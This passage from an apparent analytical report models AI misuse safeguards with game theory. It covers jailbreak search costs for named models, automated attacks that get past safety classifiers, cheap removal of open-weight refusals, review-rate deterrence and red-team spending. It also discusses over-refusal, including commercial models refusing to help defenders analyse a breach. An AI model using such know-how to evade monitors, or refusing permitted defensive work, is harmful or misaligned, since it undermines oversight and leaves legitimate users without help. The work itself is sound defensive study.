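| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

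A ">" means that the testers found no universal jailbreak. The formula would give an infinite cost for zero successes, so they assumed three. If a pool of combinations would contain three working ones on average, a tester would still find none about one time in twenty. This assumption therefore gives the lowest cost compatible with the test at 95% confidence. The real cost could be many times higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak for this kind of search to find. The figure is the same in all twelve entries, so readers can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

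The $14,200 lower bound applies only to an attacker who searches in this way. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by experts. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. The testers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which may matter most against well-protected models. Zhu and colleagues found that an automated attack of this kind got 92–100% of a small set of harmful prompts past Anthropic's classifier on three earlier Claude models, with less than 5% loss of capability.

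The dollar figures cover only the charges for using the model and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also depend on the attacker's method. Without the quick first test, the cost for Grok 4.5 rises to between $719 and $954 in the four domains where the testers found jailbreaks. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for giving s a dollar value.

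For some requests, s is close to zero. When the testers repeated detailed radiological and nuclear requests up to ten times each without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied with seven of the 36. A model that assumes every success requires a search would not account for these cases.

### Getting caught or going elsewhere

None of these studies measures L, the user's loss if caught, but a modeller can calculate how large it would need to be to deter misuse. Suppose a user with no outside option expects $1,000 worth of help from a search that costs $206. Deterrence then requires the expected loss, q·L, to be at least $794. If the provider catches one such user in a hundred, L has to be at least $79,400, far more than the value of most accounts. Catching one in two would lower that minimum to $1,588.

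Other providers are the most obvious outside option. The table above gives a rough estimate of what switching costs. A user with a cyber request who can't get past GPT-5.6 Sol could look for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at an expected cost of $206. If the help is worth $5,000 to this user from either model, o is about $4,800 before subtracting anything for the risk of getting caught. OpenAI could double the cost of jailbreaking its own model without changing what the user does, because the user has already switched to Grok 4.5.

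Users can also avoid a closed model's safeguards by switching to an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic methods can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any additional monitoring. The institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The same long cybersecurity exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) warns that these comparisons rest partly on a handful of exercises and leave out computers, labour and access to a target.

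Commey uses a welfare model, which adds up benefits and harms across society, to ask whom a developer delays by not releasing an AI model's weights. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the probability that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the weights therefore adds only q·e^(−λt) on average to what the group can do at that date, where q is the AI model's usefulness to the group.

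At the paper's illustrative rate of 0.95, 61% of sophisticated adversaries have a substitute after a year, so release adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the average one. Defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70, so release adds 50% for them. Opportunistic users would misuse a model if it were easy but won't look for a substitute, so their rate is near zero and release adds almost all of the model's usefulness for them.

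The same distinction applies to safeguards on a hosted model. In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders choose how much effort to spend on finding a substitute, and those who value the capability more spend more and find one sooner. Users with the largest v therefore tend to have the largest o. A safeguard may change little for them while stopping many opportunistic users, whose v and o are both small.

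Opportunistic misuse also has a large effect on which policy is best. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model behind controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest quarter. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they don't estimate how often controlled access is the right policy.

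Even safeguards that a skilled user can remove may be worthwhile for this reason. In a simplified version of Commey's model, they help if the harm they prevent by deterring opportunistic misuse is greater than the losses from slowing defenders' work and reducing other benefits. With the paper's illustrative values, opportunistic misuse causes harm of 0.62 a year and the safeguards deter 62% of it, a gain of 0.38. If a unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, the loss from slowing defenders is 0.20 and the loss of other benefits is 0.06. Leaving aside one-time losses, the net gain is about 0.13, and it would become a net loss if the safeguards deterred less than about 41% of opportunistic misuse.

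### The provider's payoff

The provider's payoff can be written as

U = R − χ·H − B − C − W − J.

R is revenue before any losses from the safeguards, and H is the harm that misuse does to everyone. χ (chi) is the share of that harm that the provider treats as its own. Commey uses this term for a laboratory's private incentives. B is the loss from blocking benign requests, C is the cost of computing and delay, and W is the cost of staff. J covers legal and commercial consequences, such as lawsuits or customers who leave after an incident. A modeller should leave these consequences out of χ to avoid counting them twice.

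The size of χ can determine whether a provider installs a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs the provider 20, prevents harm worth 100 to other people, and has no effect on J. If χ = 0.1, the provider would gain 10 and lose 20, so it would not install the safeguard. It would do so if χ were above 0.2, or if the law made it pay for more of the harm.

There are no measurements of H comparable to those of s. Test results are a poor substitute because a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use. Multiplying the number of jailbreaks in a test by an average harm doesn't work either, because a single jailbreak may be used by one curious person or by thousands of malicious ones. For severe and rare harms, a range of values for H reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate.

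### What safeguards cost to run

The computation a safeguard uses is easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for classifiers meant to stop an AI assistant from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest checks requests and answers separately. The second, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request, which makes it more reliable but uses 50% more compute than the first. The third runs a small classifier on all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The newest replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the assistant's internal activity that takes almost no extra compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger one.

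| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reported in 2025 that an earlier version of its classifiers added 23% to computing costs. If the oldest design in the table added about as much, the newest would add less than 1%, and C would then be small enough to leave out of many models. The evidence on protection is weaker than that on cost because it rests on few findings, with testers reporting one serious weakness in the newest design and two in the exchange classifier.

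The refusal rates include every query the system flagged, harmful or not, so refusals of benign queries make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The 2025 version refused 0.38%. Much of the improvement seems to have come before the newest design, which refuses slightly more than the previous two.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. If 1% of queries concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology queries are refused. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the newest system ran in the background on real traffic, so users had no reason to adapt to it. After deployment, some benign users might reword their requests or leave, and users seeking misuse might make more or fewer attempts.

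Less carefully tuned safeguards can have much larger side effects. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published defences on six small, older open models. The strictest, which has the model examine the user's request before answering, cut the Mistral model's acceptance of unsafe requests from 28% to 1%. But full refusals of harmless prompts containing alarming words rose from 0.4% to 80.8%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55% to about 1%. Another defence, which runs each request through the model several times, increased delay and energy use by more than 400% on a Llama model.

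A simple filter for unusual text had almost no effect on accuracy in the same tests, but it fully refused more than 40% of ordinary, safe requests on every model. Zhang and colleagues recommend filters of this kind for general-purpose assistants, although that refusal rate would make most of them unusable. The tests are weak evidence about the size of B and C for the large commercial systems, which use different defences. But they suggest that a modeller should estimate over-refusal, accuracy and delay separately, because a defence can do well on one and badly on another.

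Over-refusal can also increase H. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commercial models refused to help the company's staff analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders. If they are common, some of the loss in B should be counted in H, because attacks do more damage when the response is slow.

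Estimates of W and J are even scarcer. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing would cost about $174,000, but that is a one-time cost for one system and excludes the cost of building it. A provider can estimate W from its wages, the number of flagged accounts, and the minutes each review takes. J is harder to estimate because the worst consequences are rare, and a provider that has never had a serious incident has no record to calculate them from.

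### When a zero-sum payoff is good enough

Many models are zero-sum, which removes most of these terms. The table below gives an invented example with three classifier settings. Harm equals the user's expected gain, and the provider bears all of it.

| Setting | User's expected gain | Harm | Over-refusal | Running cost | Provider's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
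| Medium | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |

In a zero-sum model, which counts only the user's gain, the strict setting is best. If over-refusal is also counted, the medium setting is the best of the three and the strict setting is the worst. The zero-sum model's error grows with the share of benign users, because the provider then blocks more legitimate requests for each misuse attempt it stops.

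Assuming a zero-sum payoff can also lead a provider to focus on the wrong users. One user might gain 10 units from cheating on an exam and cause 2 units of harm, while another gains 1 unit from a malicious prank that causes 100 units of harm. The provider would concentrate on the first user, because a zero-sum payoff counts the user's gain as the provider's loss.

The simplification doesn't change which option is best for the provider when its other losses are the same for every option and harm rises in proportion to the user's gain. Suppose a provider has a fixed team of reviewers who can check only one of two queues. Staff costs are 4 either way, both queues contain the same number of benign accounts, and each unit of gain to a misuse-seeking user does three units of harm. The provider's payoff is −4 − 3 × (the user's gain), so the option that minimizes the user's gain also maximizes the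 provider's payoff.

A zero-sum calculation can also work when costs differ between options. Let g be both the user's gross gain and the harm, s the user's search cost, and C all the provider's costs, now including over-refusal. The payoffs are g − s for the user and −g − C for the provider. Adding C to the user's payoff and s to the provider's gives g − s + C and −g − C + s, which sum to zero. If C depends only on the provider's choice and s only on the user's, neither addition changes either side's best responses, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. The modeller can then use the faster methods for zero-sum games while still accounting for over-refusal.

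This adjustment isn't safe to use in a Stackelberg model, where the provider commits first and can influence how much effort users make. The added s would then reward the provider for wasting users' time. Bans are a problem even in a Nash model, because whether a user loses an account depends on both sides' choices, and the provider doesn't gain what the user loses.

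## Solving a single round: how often to review and how often users attempt misuse

In the simplest game with these payoffs, each side makes one decision. A classifier has flagged an account, and the provider decides whether to pay for a human review. The account's owner, if misuse-seeking, decides whether to attempt misuse. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the applications of such games.

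### The payoffs and the equilibrium

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs the provider k = 1. Misuse that escapes review costs the provider H = 50 and is worth g = 4 to the user. A review catches every attempt in time to prevent the harm, and getting caught costs the user b = 12. Refraining pays 0. (The letters k and s, which appears below, have different meanings here than in the previous section.)

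| | User refrains | User attempts misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reviews | −1, 0 | −1, −12 |
| Provider doesn't review | 0, 0 | −50, 4 |

In each cell, the provider's payoff comes first. No cell is an equilibrium, because either the provider or the user would gain by switching, so in equilibrium both must choose at random between their options. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general result that an inspection game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which inspections and violations both happen with positive probability.

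A player is willing to mix only if both actions have the same expected payoff. The provider's review probability, r, therefore has to make the user indifferent:

(1 − r)·g − r·b = 0, so r = g/(g + b) = 4/16 = 0.25.

The user's attempt probability, a, has to make the provider indifferent between reviewing and skipping a review. If every flagged account belongs to a misuse-seeking user, the provider loses a·H on average by skipping a review and k by reviewing. These losses are equal when a = k/H = 1/50 = 0.02.

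Usually, most flagged accounts are benign. In the classifier example in the first section, only about 8% of them belonged to misuse-seeking users. If that share is s, skipping a review costs s·a·H on average, and the attempt probability becomes

a = k/(s·H).

With s = 0.1, this is 1/5 = 0.2, ten times as high as before. Benign accounts make each review less likely to find misuse, so the provider is willing to review only if misuse-seeking users attempt misuse more often. Both cases have two attempts per hundred flagged accounts.

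In equilibrium, the provider loses 1 per flagged account: 0.25 from reviews and 0.75 from misuse that escapes review (0.02 × 0.75 × 50). The provider would also lose 1 per flagged account by reviewing all of them, which it could do without knowing g or b.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce attempts

Suppose the provider raises the user's loss from getting caught, b, from 12 to 28. The equilibrium review probability halves to 4/32 = 0.125. The attempt probability stays the same, because b doesn't appear in its formula. With fewer reviews and the same rate of attempts, more misuse succeeds. The provider still loses 1 per flagged account, but now 0.125 of that comes from reviews and 0.875 from misuse.

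This happens because each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. In this equilibrium, the provider can reduce attempts only by making its reviews cheaper or more effective. Halving the cost of a review, for example, halves the number of attempts.

The result also depends on the provider adjusting its review rate. If it kept reviewing a quarter of flagged accounts after raising the penalty, the expected payoff of an attempt would be 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 28 = −4, and users would stop attempting misuse until the provider lowered the rate. A provider that measures attempts just after introducing a heavier penalty might therefore see a temporary fall.

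Imperfect reviews raise both probabilities. If a review catches an attempt only 80% of the time, the provider must review 0.25/0.8, or about 31%, of flagged accounts to make users indifferent. With s = 0.1, the attempt probability rises to 0.25, because each review prevents less harm. If reviews caught fewer than a quarter of attempts, even reviewing every flagged account would not deter anyone.

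### What commitment is worth

Now suppose that the provider can commit to reviewing 25% of flagged accounts, and that users know this. Misuse-seeking users get 0 whether they attempt misuse or refrain, as before. If they break the tie in the provider's favour, they all refrain, and the provider loses only the 0.25 it spends on reviews. Its loss has fallen by three quarters with the same review rate.

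Michael Maschler studied this "inspector leadership" in 1966. Von Stengel proves more generally that, in games with two actions on each side, the inspector commits to the same probability as in the simultaneous game and gets a higher payoff, while the other player's payoff doesn't change. The review rate here is therefore the same in the Nash and Stackelberg models. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds similar overlaps in games where a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, but not all Stackelberg games have this overlap.

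The value of commitment depends on how common misuse-seeking users are among flagged accounts.

| Misuse-seeking share, s | Nash review probability | Nash attempt probability | Nash loss | Best committed review probability | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

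At s = 0.01, the formula for the attempt probability gives 2, which is impossible. Even if every misuse-seeking user makes an attempt, the expected harm from skipping a review is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, less than the review's cost of 1. Without commitment, the provider therefore never reviews, and every misuse-seeking user goes ahead. With commitment, reviews are worthwhile because they deter misuse, at an average cost of 0.25, and so prevent the expected harm of 0.5. If s is below 0.005, deterrence costs more than the harm it would prevent. Counting harm that the provider doesn't bear would lower this threshold.

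The coin toss between morning and evening reviews worked only because its result stayed secret, and the result of the provider's random choice must stay secret here too. As *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains, committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which fixed action to commit to. Suppose s = 0.1 and the provider decides at random each morning whether to review everything that day, with a one-in-four chance of doing so, and announces the result. Users refrain on review days and attempt misuse on all the others. The average loss is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4, sixteen times the loss when users know only the probability.

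### What makes a commitment believable

If the commitment works, every review finds a user who wasn't attempting misuse. The provider could save 1 each time by skipping the review, and nobody would notice immediately. Users who expect it to skip reviews will not believe the announcement, and the game goes back to the Nash equilibrium.

Von Stengel describes one solution, a "roulette wheel" that triggers an inspection with a probability others can verify. A provider could use software to select accounts at random and let an outside auditor check the logs. It could also pay for reviews in advance, since skipping a review saves nothing if reviewers are on a fixed contract and have no other work. Concern for its reputation can also make a provider keep its word, but only if the game continues beyond one round.

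Work on formal inspections usually assumes that the inspector announces its procedures. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for such inspections. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces its procedures to the other side, which complies under reasonable assumptions even though the inspections can raise false alarms.

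A fixed budget makes reviews more believable, but users can exploit it if they can see how much is left. Suppose the provider can review an account once in two days, and the account's owner, who plans one act of misuse, can see when the review happens. The average of half a review per day is twice the rate that deters users in a single round, but the owner can safely misuse the account once the provider has used its review. In von Stengel's solution, the provider reviews on the first day with probability 0.2 and otherwise waits until the second. A user who also waits has a 0.2 chance of a second day without review, when misuse is worth 4, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The provider can prevent this by hiding whether it has used the review.

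Users also have little direct evidence of reviews. A review that finds nothing looks the same to the account's owner as no review, and when deterrence works, there are no bans for users to see. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which outsiders can't tell some of the defender's actions apart, and treats the defender's power to commit as dependent on what outsiders can observe. A provider may therefore have to publish evidence of its reviews to commit to a review rate.

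### Why the provider should review more than the minimum

At exactly 0.25, deterrence depends on indifferent users choosing to refrain. If they all attempt misuse instead, the provider's loss with s = 0.1 rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that, for almost all payoffs, if the leader's best commitment is a mixed strategy, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Von Stengel's remedy is to commit to a slightly higher probability. At 0.26, the expected payoff from an attempt is 0.74 × 4 − 0.26 × 12 = −0.16, so users strictly prefer to refrain, and the extra reviews add only 0.01 per account to the provider's loss.

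A margin that small works only if users know the review rate exactly. Suppose instead that each user learns what happened to 20 flagged accounts, treats the share reviewed as the true rate, and attempts misuse if that share is below 25%. If the true rate is 25%, about 41% of users will see fewer than five reviews and make an attempt. The provider's loss is then about 1.81, more than it would lose without commitment. If the true rate is 45%, fewer than 2% of users will see so few reviews, and the loss falls to about 0.50.

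Giving users more observations doesn't help if the provider stays at exactly 0.25, because the share they see will still fall below the true rate about half the time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves more generally that if the best commitment is mixed and the leader's payoff drops sharply at the point where the follower is indifferent, the leader gets the ideal payoff only when followers observe the commitment perfectly. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because the leader's payoff has no such drop.

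Errors in the estimated payoffs have a similar effect. If the help is worth 5 to users instead of 4, the provider needs to review 5/17, or about 29%, of flagged accounts. If it reviews only 25%, all misuse-seeking users make an attempt and the provider loses 4 per flagged account, compared with 0.30 if it had reviewed 30% and deterred them. The provider loses much more by reviewing slightly too little than by reviewing slightly too much, so it should allow for the highest plausible g and the lowest plausible b.

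That advice may not hold when a few users value the help far more than the rest. Suppose that s = 0.1 and that one in ten misuse-seeking users gains 36 instead of 4. Deterring everyone takes a review rate of 36/48 = 0.75, which gives the provider a loss of 0.75. At a review rate of 0.25, only the users who gain 36 make attempts, and the provider's loss is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.625. The provider would choose to deter most users and accept some misuse from the others, unless their successful attempts do more harm than usual.

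### Mixing as a frequency in a population

Nash suggested reading a mixed strategy as shares of a population, so that no user has to choose at random. But if both actions give users the same payoff, it is unclear why the share who attempt misuse would be exactly the one that keeps the provider indifferent. The economist John Harsanyi answered this objection in 1973 with the purification theorem, which shows that a mixed equilibrium can approximate a situation in which nobody randomizes but each person has slightly different private information about their own payoffs.

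In the review game with s = 0.1, suppose that each misuse-seeking user's gain is somewhere between 3.8 and 4.2, with every value equally likely, and that only the user knows it. The price of a review varies in the same way between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on how busy the reviewers are, and only the provider knows it. Users attempt misuse if their gain is above some cutoff, and the provider reviews if the price is below another. The two cutoffs have to be consistent:

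- A user is indifferent when the gain equals 12r/(1 − r).
- The provider is indifferent when the price equals 0.1 × 50 × a = 5a.

Solving these together gives cutoffs of about 4.12 for the gain and 0.976 for the price. The provider reviews about 25.6% of the time, and about 19.5% of users who seek misuse attempt it. Every player not exactly at a cutoff strictly prefers one action. As the two ranges shrink, the percentages approach 25% and 20%, the probabilities in the original game.

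An attempt probability of 0.2 can therefore mean that the 20% of users with the most to gain attempt misuse while the rest refrain. A provider could compare this with its records by estimating the share of misuse-seeking accounts that make an attempt in a given period.

Harsanyi's proof assumes that the small differences in payoffs are independent. That is reasonable if they come from users' personal circumstances, but a widely shared jailbreak raises many users' gains at once. The share of users making attempts could then swing sharply instead of staying near the equilibrium frequency.

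### Randomizing a classifier's threshold

In the review game, the provider treats every flagged account alike. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the attacker choose among many kinds of behaviour and the defender choose which to flag. Each kind of behaviour, v, gives the attacker a reward R(v). If the defender flags it, the attacker loses a fixed amount c_d but keeps the reward. The defender loses R(v), gains c_d for each detection, and loses c_fa for each normal user it flags by mistake. Normal users behave according to a known distribution and don't respond to the classifier.

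With n kinds of behaviour, there are 2ⁿ ways to decide which to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only the n + 1 threshold classifiers, which flag every behaviour whose reward to an attacker is above some level. In most cases the defender has to choose the threshold at random, because attackers could stay just below a fixed one.

An invented example with three kinds of request illustrates the equilibrium. A misuse-seeking user loses c_d = 10 when caught, the provider loses c_fa = 2 for each false alarm, and one user in ten is misuse-seeking.

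| Request | Reward to a misuse-seeking user | Share of benign requests | Probability of a flag | Share of misuse-seeking requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 60% | 0 | 28% |
| Medium | 5 | 30% | 0.3 | 54% |
| Serious | 8 | 10% | 0.6 | 18% |

The provider flags nothing with probability 0.4, only serious requests with probability 0.3, and both medium and serious requests with probability 0.3. Each 0.3 is the difference in reward between neighbouring levels (3) divided by the penalty (10). A misuse-seeking user then expects a payoff of 2 whether the request is mild (2), medium (5 − 0.3 × 10) or serious (8 − 0.6 × 10).

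Misuse-seeking users make medium and serious requests in the ratio 54 to 18, or three to one, the same as benign users. If a larger share of their requests were serious, the provider would gain by always flagging serious requests. Attackers in this model therefore imitate normal users' mix of requests, but only among the kinds of behaviour that reward them most.

The provider gains nothing from commitment here. For any fixed mix of thresholds, anything that raises the attacker's payoff lowers the provider's by the same amount, so the attacker's best choice is also the worst one for the provider. Dritsoula and colleagues show that the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, which the provider can solve with a linear program, a standard method for optimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. The provider's equilibrium strategy also guarantees its equilibrium payoff whatever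 attackers do. The review game differs because the provider gains nothing from the 12 that a user loses when caught, so deterring that user prevents the harm without giving up any income.

These results depend on several assumptions that Dritsoula and colleagues discuss. One is that attackers keep their reward even when caught. This fits malicious apps that make money before the store removes them, but not spam that a filter blocks before delivery. For an AI assistant, it holds when accounts are reviewed after the user has the answer, but not when an output classifier withholds the answer. Other assumptions are that the penalty is the same for every kind of attack, that there is only one type of attacker, and that both sides know all the payoffs.

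The exact probabilities fail if the provider misjudges those payoffs. If getting caught costs users 5 instead of 10, the flag probabilities in the table give them an expected payoff of 2 from a mild request, 3.5 from a medium one and 5 from a serious one, so they all make serious requests. Thresholds also require ranking requests by their value to attackers, and there may be no single ranking if attackers want different things.

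### When a stronger classifier is worth using

A provider may also have to choose between two classifiers, one more accurate on ordinary inputs and the other harder to fool. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) analyses this choice using image classifiers. In one published comparison, training a classifier to resist manipulated images reduced its accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.2% to 87.3%. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 17% of images are manipulated. For another training method, this threshold was about 10%.

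Let Δacc be the accuracy that the stronger classifier loses on normal inputs and Δrob the accuracy it gains on manipulated ones. If both classifiers cost the same to run, the defender should keep the ordinary one whenever the largest share of inputs that an attacker can manipulate is at most

Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob).

This rule holds whatever attackers decide to do, so the defender can use it without knowing their payoffs. But it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and Samsinger and colleagues assume that errors on normal and manipulated inputs are equally bad. Suppose that a stronger safeguard makes the right decision on 97% of benign requests instead of 99%, and on 80% of misuse attempts instead of 40%. The break-even share of misuse attempts is then 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. If missing a misuse attempt is 100 times as bad as blocking a benign request, the 0.40 gain on misuse attempts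 (Δrob) counts 100 times as much, and the break-even share falls to about 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The published percentages are therefore a poor guide for severe harms.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium under some conditions, but Samsinger and colleagues doubt that it matters much in practice. An attacker who spends little on each attempt and faces no penalty for failure will attack even when the chance of success is small, and they note that most such crimes currently go unpunished. The same is true in the review game when penalties are light. As b falls towards zero, g/(g + b) approaches 1, so deterring misuse requires reviewing nearly every account.

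They also call the mixed equilibrium "very unstable", since a small change in one side's probabilities makes the other switch entirely to one action. This is true when attackers are identical. If their gains differ, as in the purification example, a small increase in the review rate deters only the users close to the cutoff. The gains in that example range only from 3.8 to 4.2, however, so raising the rate from 25.6% to 26% would deter them all.

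### Choosing an answer without knowing the user's intent

The provider can also apply game theory to the answer itself. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, consider an AI model that has several possible answers to a request, including a safe refusal, and doesn't know whether the user is benign. Each answer i gets two scores relative to the refusal: its extra helpfulness, Mᵢ, and its extra risk, Δᵢ. A linear program then chooses the probability πᵢ of giving each answer:

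maximize Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

where T is the highest average extra risk that the provider accepts. If no mix satisfies the limit, the system refuses.

Suppose a general answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a risk of 1, a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 8 and a risk of 6, and T = 2. The best mix gives the general answer 80% of the time and the detailed one 20%. Its average risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and its average helpfulness is 4. A filter that removed every answer with a risk above 2 would leave only the general answer, with a helpfulness of 3.

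The same mix is risky if a misuse-seeking user can repeat the request. If the system makes a fresh random choice each time, a user who asks ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting the detailed answer at least once. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh mention that a system can instead always give the most probable answer, here the general one. Repeating the request then doesn't help the user, but the system loses the extra helpfulness of the mix. Their model covers a single exchange, so it doesn't account for repetition.

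The user also makes no choices in this game. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh represent intent as a chance event, with one outcome that rewards helpfulness and another that penalizes excess risk. The program can find a cautious answer for a given mix of users, but it can't predict whether that answer will attract or deter misuse without something like the user's payoffs in the review game.

In exchange, the program doesn't require an estimate of what misuse is worth to anyone. It does require accurate risk scores, but lowering the risk limit can compensate for small errors. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every score is within ε of the truth, lowering the limit from T to T − 2ε keeps the true average risk below T. The error counts twice because the answer's score and the refusal's score can both be wrong. With ε = 0.5, the limit in the example falls from 2 to 1, and the program always selects the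 general answer. If ε is more than 1, the system refuses.

The method did well in tests when the risk scores were good. On 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 prepared answers, a filter with the best fixed threshold chose a safe answer 338 times, while the linear program chose one 419 times using the same scores. Many of the additional safe answers had middling scores, and people had judged them harmless. But when a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored the answers itself, the program chose harmful ones about 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% to 31.2% for six simpler ranking methods. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poorly calibrated scores. The theorem does not protect against such errors unless the provider knows how large they can be.

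## Choosing how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses

The review game took the safeguards as given and asked how often the provider should check accounts. A provider also has to decide how much to spend on the safeguards themselves: on finding weaknesses before attackers do, and on repairing the ones that attackers find first. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat this as a Stackelberg game. The provider commits to its spending, and the attacker observes it and decides how hard to search. (Several letters change meaning again below.)

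### A race for one weakness

Suppose a safeguard has one weakness that neither side has found. The provider finds it at rate m, so if m is 1 per month and nobody else is looking, the search takes a month on average. Automated tests and red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws) raise m. The attacker buys a units of search effort at a cost of c per unit and finds the weakness at rate ra, where r is the attacker's productivity. If the provider finds the weakness first, the provider closes it and the game ends. If the attacker finds it first, the exploit works until the provider repairs the weakness, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate.

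Each side's chance of winning the race is its share of the combined rate, so the probability of a compromise is

p = ra/(ra + m).

A working exploit is worth v to the attacker per unit of time. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca.

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and the attacker stops at the point where the next unit would add only what it costs:

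vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) = c.

With θ = vr/c, this gives ra + m = √(θm/μ), and the attacker's best response is

a* = (√(θm/μ) − m)/r.

If the result is zero or negative, the attacker doesn't search. That happens when mμ ≥ θ, which is the condition for deterrence. The provider can meet it by searching faster, repairing faster or both, and it needs to do more of either when exploits are valuable or easy to find. Below the threshold, substituting a* into the formula for p gives

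p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

and the expected time for which the system is compromised is p/μ.

The table works this out for v = 4 and r = c = 1, so that θ = 4.

| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Attacker's effort | Probability of compromise | Expected compromise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
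| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from m = μ = 1, doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate lowers the probability of compromise to about 0.29. Faster repair lowers this probability, even though repair comes after the compromise, because an exploit that lasts half as long is worth less effort. It also shortens the compromises that still happen, so doubling the repair rate cuts the expected time compromised to 0.15, half the expected time when the discovery rate is doubled instead.

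The attacker's effort is a poor measure of the provider's success. When m rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker has to search harder to compete, so its effort rises by a third, but it succeeds less often. A provider that counted only attempts would wrongly conclude that its new red team had made things worse.

### When it pays to leave attack profitable

Let κ be the price of raising the discovery rate by one unit, η the price of raising the repair rate by one unit, and L the provider's loss per unit of compromise time. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, κ = 1.5, η = 2 and L = 8, and the provider already has m = μ = 1 without spending anything more. Their formulas give these results for five possible plans:

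| Plan | m | μ | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Best plan with discovery only | 1.78 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.67 | 3.83 | 0.33 |
| Best plan with repair only | 1 | 1.65 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 3.03 | 0.36 |
| Best plan overall | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 | 0.33 |
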